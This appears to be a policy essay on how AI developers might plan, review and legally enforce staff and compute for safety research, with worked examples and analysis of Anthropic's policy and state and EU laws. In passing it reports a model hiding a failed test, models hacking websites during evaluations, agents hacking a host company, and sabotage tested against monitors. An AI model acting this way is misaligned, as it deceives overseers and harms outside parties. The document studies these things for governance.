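| Risks, in order | Loss of control (a model hid a failed test in 3 of 200 trials); biological weapons (testers could not rule out serious help to a novice); theft (outside testers reached an internal server) |
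| Purposes | Half of safety research on loss of control, a quarter on biological weapons, a quarter on exploratory work; protection against theft comes from the security budget |
| Milestones | Test the monitor against planted sabotage by 30 June, repeat the test on the newest model by 31 December, and give the board both results |
| Staff | From 50 full-time equivalents to 58 by 30 June and 65 by 31 December: 10 transfers from capability research and 5 new hires |
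| Chips | First call on the planned share, a longest wait of 48 hours, and a proportional share of the newest chips |
| Reserve | Up to 10 percent of all chips within four hours, with a limit of 1 unit a year; safety research has first use of idle reserve chips |
| Permitted shortfall | 10 percent of any safety amount in a quarter, made up in the next |
| Larger cuts | Chief executive only, in writing, after hearing the chief risk officer and telling the board's risk committee |
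| Reporting | Published totals within 30 days of each quarter's end; the full breakdown to the regulator |

Two invented entries show how the log of exceptions would work.

| Date | Use | Units missing | Decided by | Reason | To make up by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 May | Safety research | 0.08 | Head of infrastructure | Cooling failure in a data centre | 30 September |
| 9 August | Safety research | 0.30 | Chief executive | High demand after a product launch | 31 December |

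The May shortfall is about 5 percent of the quarter's amount, so the company only has to record it and make up the difference. The August shortfall is 17 percent, so it has to go to the chief executive. One shortfall of that size is understandable, but if there were three in a year, the board could reasonably conclude that the company was treating its safety research allocation as spare capacity for its products.

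Under this plan, customers lose nothing, and capability research gets about 8 percent less compute than in 2026. In the last quarter, its compute is 11 percent below the 2026 average, which would slow the research by about 6 percent under Gan's square-root assumption. The head of research will probably object. But a real developer's total compute would also be growing. If the total doubled by the fourth quarter and every use kept its planned share, capability research would have 21 units, compared with 11.85 in an average quarter of 2026. The added safety research could then run entirely on new chips, without shrinking any existing project.

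The plan's main weakness is that it doesn't prove that 8 units is better than 6 or 12, and its split between purposes is an informed guess. However, each line has an owner whom a reviewer can question.

### A plan for a company that adapts a model

A company that adapts another developer's model to summarise medical records needs a much shorter plan. Some frontier developers already tailor their policies to their business. METR notes that NVIDIA's and Cohere's frameworks emphasise risks in particular fields instead of focusing only on catastrophes.

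Suppose the medical company has 80 employees and produces 200,000 summaries a month.

| Part | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Scope and period | The summary product and everyone who works on it, January to December 2027 |
| Risks and evidence | Wrong summaries (doctors found a serious error in 12 of the last 2,000 they checked); leaked records (no known leak, but no outside test since 2025) |
| Staff | Two doctors to check summaries, one security engineer and one tester |
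| Money | $150,000 for two outside security tests |
| Amount of checking | 1 percent of all summaries, chosen at random |
| Reliance on the supplier | The supplier protects the original model from theft and trains it to refuse harmful requests; it gives 30 days' notice of any change |
| Milestone | Halve the rate of serious errors by 30 September |
| Incidents | The security engineer can switch the product off at any hour without asking permission |
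| Cuts | Only the managing director can reduce the checking, after telling the hospitals |
| Reporting | Error rates, staff in post and test results to the hospitals every six months |

The plan doesn't reserve a share of compute, so its growth clause is based on the amount of checking instead. If each check takes six minutes, checking 1 percent of 200,000 summaries takes 200 hours a month, which two doctors can manage alongside other duties. If the number of summaries doubles, checking will take 400 hours, and the company will have to hire a third doctor or admit that it is checking a smaller share.

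A numerical milestone makes sense here because the company can measure errors directly. The same doctors need to use the same definition of a serious error throughout, or the rate could fall because they have become more lenient.

The medical company can still face a queue, which its supplier controls. Suppliers often limit how many requests a customer can send per minute, so rerunning 5,000 summaries on a new version of the model may take a tester a week instead of a day. In METR's example, evaluation teams get rate limits high enough for thorough testing. A small company should ask for the same in its contract, before the supplier gives 30 days' notice of a change.

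Keeping the plan short also matters financially. Tomei and colleagues cite research in which tripling a start-up's compliance costs could turn an operating margin of 13 percent into a loss of 7 percent. They conclude that disclosure requirements should depend on a company's size. METR's template suggests contact with an outside auditor every three to six months. For a company whose main danger is a wrong summary, reporting every six months is probably often enough, because the doctors will see a rise in errors long before the next report is due.

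## Reviewing and updating the plan

The hypothetical developer's plan for 2027 allocates 1.80 units of compute to safety research in the third quarter. By the end of September, the company may have a stronger model, a surprising test result and more chips than it expected. The company needs to regularly compare planned with actual use, explain any gaps, test whether the work lowered risk, revise the plan and record the reasons.

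The company owed safety research 1.88 units for the quarter: 1.80 under the plan and 0.08 carried over from a cooling failure in May. It delivered 1.58. The chief executive gave the other 0.30 to customers after a product launch, so the company owes safety research 2.30 units in the fourth quarter.

Explaining the gap takes more work. "High demand after a product launch" explains where the chips went, but the company chose the launch date and could have set chips aside for it. A reviewer should find out who forecast the demand, whether the next launch will cause the same shortfall, and which experiments the safety team put off. If one of them was the sabotage test that the plan promises by 31 December, a fairly small shortfall has put a milestone at risk, though in October the company still has time to respond.

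### Testing whether the work lowered risk

Suppose a company's monitor caught 12 of 100 planted acts of sabotage in June. In December an improved monitor caught 18 of 100, but by then a newer model was writing the sabotage. The rise of six could easily be chance, and the board might conclude that the research had achieved little. Running both monitors on both sets of sabotage would better separate the monitor's improvement from any change in how hard the sabotage is to catch.

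| | Sabotage by June's model | Sabotage by December's model |
|---|---|---|
| June's monitor | 12 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| December's monitor | 40 of 100 | 18 of 100 |

The new monitor catches more than three times as much sabotage as the old one on either set, so the research worked. But the newer model hides sabotage much better, so 82 acts in 100 still get through, compared with 88 in June, and the company is hardly safer. The company should probably give this work more compute or try another method. If the board looked only at the change in risk, it might cancel a successful project.

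Exploratory research rarely produces figures like these, but a reviewer can still ask whether its results changed a decision, such as when to release a model or how to train it.

### Calendar reviews and triggers

The company could check its figures every quarter and reconsider the whole plan once a year. Reviews on fixed dates are easy to verify, and they catch slow changes that never look urgent, such as a team that loses one engineer every few months. But a model can gain a dangerous ability the week after a review, so the plan should also list events that trigger an early review.

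| Trigger | Possible wording | What the company reconsiders |
|---|---|---|
| New capability | "A model passes a danger test that all earlier models failed" | Protections against that danger |
| Incident | "A model harms someone outside the company, or a safeguard fails for more than a day" | Ranking of risks, monitoring and the reserve |
| Jump in compute | "Total compute exceeds the forecast by a quarter" | Every amount and share |
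| Missed milestone | "A milestone is 30 days late" | Staff and chips for that work |

The compute trigger has to be defined relative to the forecast. If a developer's compute doubles every six months, it grows by 25% in less than two months, so a trigger set at 25% growth since the last review would go off more often than the quarterly reviews take place.

A triggered review needs a deadline, perhaps 14 days, and the existing safety allocations should stay in force until the review ends. Otherwise a developer could use an incident as an excuse to suspend them.

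### What Anthropic's policy requires

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary frontier safety framework, includes both kinds of review. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced most of the earlier text. Four smaller revisions followed. The latest appears to be version 3.4, in force since 8 July.

The policy commits Anthropic to maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals for security, misuse safeguards, alignment and policy. All full-time staff can see the complete roadmap, and the public gets a redacted version. The goals are not firm commitments, but Anthropic promises to report whether it meets them and to "strive to avoid" weakening a goal just because it can't achieve it.

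It also has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes the main dangers, the evidence about what the models can do, the protections in place and the remaining risk, and explains whether the benefits justify that risk. The report also has to cover missed roadmap goals and any protections that changed since the last report.

Anthropic must produce an analysis between reports when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed. A finding that a model used inside the company could pose significantly greater risks also requires an analysis, which Anthropic must publish within 30 days.

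The first of these triggers soon caused a dispute over Mythos, a powerful model that Anthropic initially gave only to selected partners. The policy didn't define a public release, but *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos* argues that the company broke its own rule, because no sensible definition could include a later release to 40 more organisations but exclude the earlier one to the launch partners. Anthropic revised the rule on such analyses in May. A trigger such as "the first use by anyone outside the company" would have been much harder to dispute.

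Anthropic's policy does not specify amounts of staff or compute. It assigns the Responsible Scaling Officer to oversee "the allocation of sufficient resources". The first version called for using 1 percent of compute to draw out a model's abilities in tests. Anthropic removed that figure in October 2024, explaining that specific methods can become outdated.

Anthropic (2026) records on its page of policy updates that it finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months because it thought the shorter one led to rushed work. That may well be true, but a company that relaxes a rule right after missing it needs better evidence than its own account, because it is likely to see a rule that is easier to keep as an improvement.

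### How Anthropic grades its goals

Anthropic grades its own progress toward its goals. Its roadmap lists every change with a date and usually a reason (Anthropic, 2026), and Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) keeps the old wording. The table shows the status of the February goals on 19 October.

| Goal | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Met, with two projects |
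| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Met on 29 March |
| Policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Logged as met on 8 July |
| Check that training follows Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October |
| Automated attacks on its own misuse filters | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October |
| Automated investigation of attacks by users | 1 January 2027 | Open |
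| Central records of all critical AI development | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Broad improvements in security | 1 July 2027 | Open, with goals added |

Of Anthropic's promises, the one on automated attacks has the best evidence. Anthropic had promised a system at least as good at getting past its filters for biological and chemical weapons as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for successful attacks. It tested the system on eight questions against three generations of biological weapons filters. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. Anthropic judged the results itself, but against a clear standard it had set eight months earlier.

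Anthropic had promised to check a representative sample of its training data against the constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave. It ran the check, found nothing that other reviews weren't already catching and stopped running it routinely. It also tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it had intended. It retired the whole goal 18 days after the deadline, while it considers what would work better.

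Dropping a check that finds nothing is reasonable if there is nothing to find. But *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) lists other training problems that Anthropic disclosed in August, including a production run that trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour. Before Anthropic dropped the check, an independent reviewer could have asked whether it should have covered such problems.

### What happened to the pledge to pause

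Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) begins with a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards keep the risk acceptable. Version 3 replaces this with promises that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic clearly leads in building highly capable models (roughly, those that could replace its researchers or double the pace of AI progress), it will delay development until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It can stop waiting if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
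- If every competitor near that level has strong protections, Anthropic will match them, and delay if it has to.
- If one competitor adopts a better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will try to match it but won't necessarily delay.

Anthropic's reason is that the total danger depends on all developers. If the careful ones stop while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones can no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic concedes that this hasn't happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. Version 3.1 adds a clearer statement that the company can still choose to pause in other circumstances.

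In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi says these promises leave out the most likely case, in which a strong competitor has weaker protections and Anthropic has no significant lead. Anthropic also decides whether its own safety argument is strong, and a company under pressure can usually convince itself that it is. Another of thezvi's objections is that the policy no longer keeps the company practically able to pause. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes an initial reaction that was "rather negative", but points out that Anthropic didn't lower any existing protections.

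The racing models, in which a firm that slows down alone loses ground, give Anthropic's argument some support. But Anthropic already had competitors when it published its first policy in 2023, so a promise that depended on what they did would have been honest from the start. Anthropic added the condition in 2026, when it thought AI might be able to automate much of its research by early 2027. An unconditional promise could have become very hard to keep at about that time.

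### METR's review of the first Risk Report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, concluded in one section that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. In May, METR published a review of that section. Anthropic had given METR additional material in confidence for the review.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about the use of its model. The survey had too few respondents, and its answer options were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which can matter when a survey is small. With 15 respondents, for example, one answer changes the result by nearly 7 percentage points. METR also thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research before automating all of it.

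METR agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that emerged after the report, including its own tests of the model. On the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed. It would also be useful for reviewers of an allocation plan to assess the reasoning separately from the conclusion, because a company can allocate a sensible amount to safety for bad reasons, and the same reasoning may produce a bad amount next year.

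The review was also slow compared with model development. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* applies only to Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, but Anthropic had a stronger model, Mythos Preview, by April.

### The error that Anthropic found itself

METR had reviewed only one section of the report, and the most serious error was in another section. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) says Anthropic disclosed in its second Risk Report, on 14 August, that its filters against biological weapons did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access, and many of the firms that supplied them could not have screened out a dangerous applicant.

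The February report had not considered these platforms, so Anthropic raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". A scheduled review could have caught the problem if it had required a list of everywhere the filters didn't run. Waiting for an incident to trigger a review would not have helped, because the setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging.

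Anthropic had a model search the contractors' messages for misuse, and it flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the 378, and found no clear misuse. This is good but limited evidence, because if 35 of the 378 had been misuse, a random sample of 30 would still have had about a 5% chance of missing all of them.

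The same August report raised its rating of the current risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. But in October, Anthropic's roadmap still rated the risk of catastrophic sabotage as very low, in a passage dated February and headed as a description of today's models. A review should end with a check of every other document that uses the old rating.

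Anthropic's openness about these problems changed the mind of at least one critic, thezvi, who had doubted that Risk Reports would be worth much and now thinks they reveal a good deal that the company didn't have to disclose.

### What each reviewer can see

| Reviewer | What it can see | What may bias it |
|---|---|---|
| Line managers | Daily work, waiting times, failed experiments | They want larger teams and have to answer for failures |
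| Internal audit | Logs, invoices and staff records across the company | Executives it audits may control its budget and promotions |
| Board committee | Totals, exceptions and business plans | It relies on management's summaries and answers to investors |
| Outside experts | Whatever the company shows them | They may want more access or more contracts |
| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand, often from several companies | Political pressure, or staff who hope to work in the industry |

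A company can partly compensate for these biases by having both internal and outside reviewers examine the same document. For example, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published an internal review and one by METR alongside their assessment, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. Internal reviewers know where to look for problems, and outside reviewers can disagree without risking their jobs.

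Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers exclude anyone with a financial interest in the company or a close personal relationship with someone who works there. Reviewers also shouldn't depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies for their income or reputation. This test is weak, because an organisation could earn 90 percent of its income from AI developers and still pass. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body independent of investors that helps choose Anthropic's directors, must approve the final choice of reviewer.

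Anthropic has to commission an outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out information that readers would need to judge the risk. Anthropic decides when a model is highly capable, and it revised that definition twice between February and July. In April, the trust gained the power to demand a review, but it had not used that power by August. A separate review, about once a year, checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, such as finishing reports on time, but not whether the reports' conclusions are correct.

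Anthropic also had an AI model, Mythos 5, check the draft of its August report for omissions and misrepresentations, with access to internal messages, documents and code. According to The Next Web, the review took 24 minutes. Mythos 5 found one section more reassuring than the evidence supported, and criticised the company for completely redacting an important incident. Few outside experts could search so much material, but the reviewer was Anthropic's own product. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published the report without fully addressing them.

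### Revising a commitment honestly

Increases in the effort or compute allocated to safety should take effect immediately, but cuts should require notice, a stated reason, consent from someone who doesn't gain from the cut, and a permanent record of the old version of the plan.

The plan could require 30 days' notice before a change to an allocated amount takes effect. In an emergency, the chief executive could cut an amount immediately, but the cut would lapse after 14 days unless the board's risk committee approved it. Anthropic's policy requires only that a new version be public by the day it takes effect, so staff and outsiders may learn of a change too late to object.

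When a company revises a commitment, it should explain what it has learned since making it. In May, for example, Anthropic postponed part of an ambitious security project from 15 May to 30 September. It announced the delay ten days before the deadline and explained that staff would speed up a broader set of security improvements instead. The resources stayed in security, and the company finished the postponed work by the new date. This is roughly what an honest revision looks like, although the public log doesn't show who approved the change.

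Anthropic's change to its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons is harder to assess. The old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" certain groups of attackers. Since May, a model must be able to replace scarce human experts to meet the threshold. Anthropic says this matches the danger more closely. But in August it reported that its models might give relevant attackers significant help and that they did not meet the new threshold, so they may have stayed below it only because of the rewording. thezvi accepts that rules sometimes need relaxing, but argues that a company should be much more reluctant to relax them when a model is about to cross the threshold, even if that has some downsides.

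Independent consent matters most in a case like this. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust can object to changes but cannot veto them. For an allocation plan, the simplest improvement would be to let a similar body veto cuts to safety resources and leave increases to management.

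Anthropic does best at preserving old versions. It keeps every edition of its policy online, often with the changes marked, and its archive of roadmap goals includes deadlines that were later replaced. Without these records, few readers would know that the policy once reserved 1 percent of compute for a safety task.

### The reallocations of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This prompted Anthropic to re-examine its own tests. According to thezvi, Anthropic found 141,006 cases in which a model under evaluation had unintended access to the internet, including three in which the model hacked real websites. After the incidents, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and OpenAI paused some of its training. Axios reported that Anthropic did not slow development across the company.

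A safety allocation plan probably wouldn't have prevented the incidents. Anthropic didn't know that its test environment was open to the internet, so it couldn't have budgeted for closing it off. But a plan could have set aside staff to re-examine old tests every quarter, and they might have found the problem before another company's incident revealed it.

A plan could have helped the response more by naming engineers to be trained in advance. If a product engineer needs four weeks to learn a security team's systems, 150 of them spend 600 engineer-weeks learning before they can help much. If a company had already trained 30 of them, those 30 could have started work on the first day.

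The plan should also set out how to use the chips that a pause frees. Suppose the hypothetical developer stopped half its capability research for two weeks in the third quarter. That would free about 0.8 units, nearly half of what safety research gets in the whole quarter. The safety team could use this compute if it had experiments ready. Otherwise, the company would probably use the chips to serve customers, and the pause would add nothing to its safety research. The plan also has to allow for work that continues after the incident, such as OpenAI's new monitoring.

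Both companies reacted quickly without a public allocation plan, which is some evidence that a plan isn't needed in an emergency. A badly written plan could have delayed them by requiring consent for an increase. But a sudden reallocation tends to respond to the latest incident, which may not involve the company's most serious risk. It is also hard to tell how much of the reallocated effort should count as safety work. Customers value reliability and privacy work even when there is no risk of catastrophe, so a company that reported all 150 engineers as new safety staff would be exaggerating.

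A plan would have required the company to record how many engineers went to each kind of work, what they were supposed to finish and when they could return to their old jobs. Without that record, the engineers could gradually return to product work over the following months, and a reviewer would have no original number to compare with the current one.

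## Making a plan binding by law

A company can keep a complete record of missing chips without doing anything about them, but a law could require it to act. The EU, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring the largest AI developers to manage severe risks and document how they do it. None sets a minimum amount of compute for safety. The closest provision is one measure in a voluntary EU code.

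### Publishing, following and adequacy

A law can require a developer to publish a plan, to follow its published plan, or to have a plan that is good enough for the risks. The duty that applies largely determines what an authority has to prove.

| Duty | What the authority must prove | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a plan | The plan is missing or lacks a required part | The company's website |
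| Follow the plan | The plan promised more than 1.5 units | A clear promise and the compute records |
| Have an adequate plan | 1.5 units is too little for the risks | Expert judgment about how much is enough |

A duty to publish a plan is easy to enforce, but it doesn't secure any compute for the safety team. A duty to follow the plan can, if the plan specifies an amount. But a company can satisfy both duties by promising very little. Only a duty to make the plan adequate prevents this, and it requires a regulator to decide how much safety effort is enough, which nobody can yet do with much confidence.

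### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, includes the first two duties. It defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large developers must write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework.

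The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten topics, including danger thresholds, protections, outside assessment, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models inside the company. Staff, money and compute for safety are not among the ten, and the closest topic is internal governance to make sure the company carries out its own processes. A company could include an allocation plan under that topic, and the figures would then probably bind it. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI developers, describes the commitments in a framework as legally binding.

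The law sets no standard for how good the framework must be. In its findings, the legislature wrote that safety will depend partly on developers taking care in proportion to foreseeable risks, but it didn't make such care a legal duty.

No state official has to approve the framework either. The company reviews it at least once a year. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of serious incidents and, normally every three months, summaries of the company's assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Only the Attorney General can sue, and the penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The bill originally allowed $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

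A company can also change its framework without permission. If the change is material, it has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Suppose a company has committed in its framework to give safety research 8 percent of its compute in the fourth quarter, but later wants some of that compute for other work. It can cut the figure to 4 percent on 20 September, publish the change by 20 October, and still comply with its framework by delivering 4 percent.

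The public may not see the figure. SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets from what they publish if they describe and justify the redaction and keep the unredacted text for five years. A developer could plausibly treat a breakdown of its compute as a trade secret.

### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have adopted most of California's approach. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the three laws as sharing a core template. None of the Illinois additions it highlights concerns an amount of staff, money or compute.

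New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its main addition is a regulator, the state's Department of Financial Services, which gets broad authority to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A new office in the department will assess large developers and issue yearly reports, as Government Technology reported when the governor signed the original act. Large developers will help pay for administering the disclosure rules, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*.

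The office could use this power to specify what a framework must contain, for example by requiring the governance part to state the amount of safety compute, the base and the period. That would be a quick way to get allocation plans without a new statute. But IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* describes the power as one to make rules that implement the act, and a developer could argue that a rule on compute goes further.

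New York, like California, reduced its penalties. Amendments signed in March 2026 cut both maximums by nine-tenths, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million.

Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, adds a requirement for outside audits. Developers with revenue above $500 million must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) reports that the companies must publish the results. The penalties are the same as New York's, and only the Illinois Attorney General can seek them. Most of the law takes effect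 on 1 January 2027, but the duties on frameworks and audits start a year later (Wilson Sonsini, 2026).

A compliance audit mainly tests whether a company followed its plan. If the company committed to "appropriate resources" for safety, an auditor will find it hard to fail it, whatever share of compute the safety team received. An auditor can check a commitment of 2 units of compute against a log of chip use.

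Two other California bills, both introduced in 2025, dealt with the people who check AI developers. SB 813, as introduced, would have let state-approved private bodies certify developers and given certified developers a defence in some lawsuits over harm. AB 1405 dealt with registering AI auditors with the state. Better auditors would make an allocation plan easier to enforce, but the law would still have to require the company to write one.

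### The EU's AI Act and its code

The EU comes closest to a duty of adequacy. Article 55 of its AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks" (activeMind.legal, *Article 55*). These are large-scale risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. The act presumes that a model poses them if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

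The act doesn't spell out how to meet this duty. The EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) fills in the details. Under Measure 8.2, companies that sign the code agree that their management bodies will oversee the allocation of resources to the people responsible for managing systemic risk. The resources include staff, money, information and "computational resources", and the allocation must be "appropriate for the systemic risks stemming from their models".

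That sentence covers three parts of an allocation plan: what the company allocates, who oversees it and what standard it must meet. It doesn't specify an amount. The code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing and mitigating systemic risk, but a company can't determine from that definition whether 3 percent of its compute is enough. The preceding measure, on responsibilities, lists arrangements that a company can adopt to be presumed compliant, but Measure 8.2 has no such list.

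The measure also applies only to people who have been assigned responsibility for managing systemic risk. That clearly includes a team that tests whether next month's model could help someone build biological weapons, but it might not include a team doing exploratory research on models that don't exist yet. A company could therefore arguably satisfy the measure while giving too few resources to the research that OpenAI's 2023 pledge was meant to protect.

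Other parts of the code would give a regulator more information. A company's report on each model has to describe the resources it gave its internal evaluation teams. The company must also give the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, an unredacted copy of its safety framework. At least every 12 months, it has to assess whether the framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it, including any instances where it didn't and why. If a company put an allocation plan in its framework, this assessment would therefore have to cover the planned amounts and any shortfall.

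### What it means that the code is voluntary

Following the code is one way to comply with the law, but companies can choose another. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* calls it a "voluntary tool" and lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among its signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign, according to Kodama and Chen. A company that doesn't sign must show that it complies by other adequate means, and can expect more questions from the AI Office.

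A signatory that gives its evaluators too little compute therefore hasn't necessarily broken the law. To fine it for that, the Commission would have to find that it intentionally or negligently infringed the AI Act itself, for example by failing to assess a serious risk. The missing compute would be evidence of that failure and would weaken the company's claim that it complies with the Act by following the code.

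The Commission would have an easier case if a company lied about its compute. *Article 91* lets it request documents and information, and *Article 101* lets it fine a company for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the Commission asked how many chip-hours a testing team received and the company reported double the true figure, the Commission could fine the company without proving that the team needed more.

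The rules became enforceable for new models in August 2026 and will become enforceable for models already on the market in August 2027, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Judging whether resources are appropriate will take experts. The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the safety chapter supported a proposal to expand the Commission's AI safety unit to 100 people. They wrote the chapter expecting it to cover only about 5 to 15 companies, but warned that the compute threshold could soon cover hundreds of models.

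| Regime | What the developer writes | Resources for safety | Who reviews | Updates | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, through the code | A framework and a report on each model | "Appropriate" staff, money and compute; no amounts | AI Office | Framework assessed at least yearly | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | A framework and a report on each new model | Not among the ten topics | The developer itself; the Attorney General can sue | At least yearly | $1 million per violation |
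| New York, RAISE Act | A similar framework | No minimum | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Modelled on California's | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 | A similar framework | No minimum | An independent auditor, every year | Modelled on California's | $1 million, then $3 million |

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A dispute in February 2026 showed how hard it can be to prove that a company broke its own framework. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated, as a precaution, as its first with "High" cybersecurity capability. OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards to keep models at that level from acting against their developer's intentions. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards and had therefore violated SB 53, Fortune reported that month.

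OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It conceded that its framework's wording was ambiguous, but said it meant to require these safeguards only for models that combine high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently on long tasks. According to OpenAI, proxy tests and its own experts' judgment had shown that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy.

The two readings require different evidence. If high cyber capability is enough to trigger the safeguards, the Attorney General only has to show that OpenAI gave the model that rating and left the safeguards out. If long-range autonomy is also necessary, the Attorney General has to prove that the model had it, although there is no settled test for autonomy and OpenAI's experts would know far more about the model than the state's lawyers.

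SB 53 excuses false statements made reasonably and in good faith, but that exception doesn't cover breaches of a framework. A court could therefore find that OpenAI honestly misread its own policy and still violated the law, though the penalty would probably be small.

The Midas Project couldn't sue OpenAI because only the Attorney General can enforce this part of the law. The dispute does not appear to have led to a penalty, but it is a strong reason to have someone outside the company check a framework for ambiguities before a release depends on it. A promise of "2 units or 8 percent of all compute, whichever is larger" leaves much less room for dispute, especially if the plan also defines safety research.

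### Why a vague plan is the easiest to obey

Suppose two developers each give safety research 1.5 units of compute in the fourth quarter. One had published a plan that promised 2 units, and the other had promised "resources appropriate to the risk". Under SB 53, the first has broken its framework and could face a penalty of up to $1 million, while the second has probably complied.

A duty to follow one's own plan therefore penalises the company whose plan is more informative, and a sensible lawyer would advise it to replace the number with a vague description in next year's plan. Coglianese and Lazer's model of planning rules shows a related problem, that firms plan less ambitiously if they have to carry out whatever they write.

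A law can make plans less vague by requiring each one to state an amount for each quarter, the base it is measured against, a definition of safety work and the person responsible. An authority could then reject a plan that promises only "appropriate resources" as incomplete under the duty to publish, which is the easiest duty to enforce. A company could still state a very low figure, but investors, journalists and employees could compare it with other companies' figures.

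The law could also require the company to give its reasons for the amount. The regulator would then have to show that the reasoning was missing or contradicted the company's own evidence, which is easier than proving that 1.5 units is too little. For example, a company that ranks loss of control as its worst risk might give work on it only 2 percent of its safety compute. The company might have a good reason, such as a shortage of promising experiments, but it would have to write that reason down. The EU code already takes this approach to risk by requiring a company to justify in detail why it considers a model's risks acceptable.

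Requirements to publish a plan and follow it seem ready to become law now. A rule that sets a fixed number for how much safety effort is adequate would be premature, because so little is known about the returns to safety research. Until there is better evidence, requiring developers to give reasons for their allocations is a reasonable substitute.

### Whether a fine exceeds the saving

Anthropic's compute and infrastructure reportedly cost $5.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026. If a developer of that size promised 5 percent of this spending to safety research and used it for something else, it would gain about $278 million worth of compute for other work. The maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million, about 0.4 percent of that gain.

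SB 53 doesn't specify whether such a shortfall counts as one violation or as one for each day, model or sentence of the plan that was broken. The Attorney General would need 278 violations for the penalties to match the gain. In New York or Illinois, where the maximum penalty rises to $3 million after the first violation, it would take 94.

The EU's maximum fine is much larger. For a company with a worldwide turnover of $10 billion in the previous financial year, 3 percent is $300 million, slightly more than the gain from one quarter. If the shortfall continued for a year at the same level of spending, the company would gain about $1.1 billion, and its turnover would have to be at least $37 billion for the maximum fine to match that gain.

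There is a simple way to generalise this. Let C be a company's yearly spending on compute and R its turnover. Withholding 5 percent of compute gains it 0.05 × C, and the largest fine is 0.03 × R. The fine is larger only if

C < 0.6 × R

so a company that spends more than 60 percent of its turnover on compute could gain more than it risks. The position is worse for fast-growing companies because the fine depends on the previous year's turnover. If turnover has tripled since then, the maximum fine is only 1 percent of this year's turnover, and it exceeds the gain only if compute costs less than 20 percent of this year's turnover.

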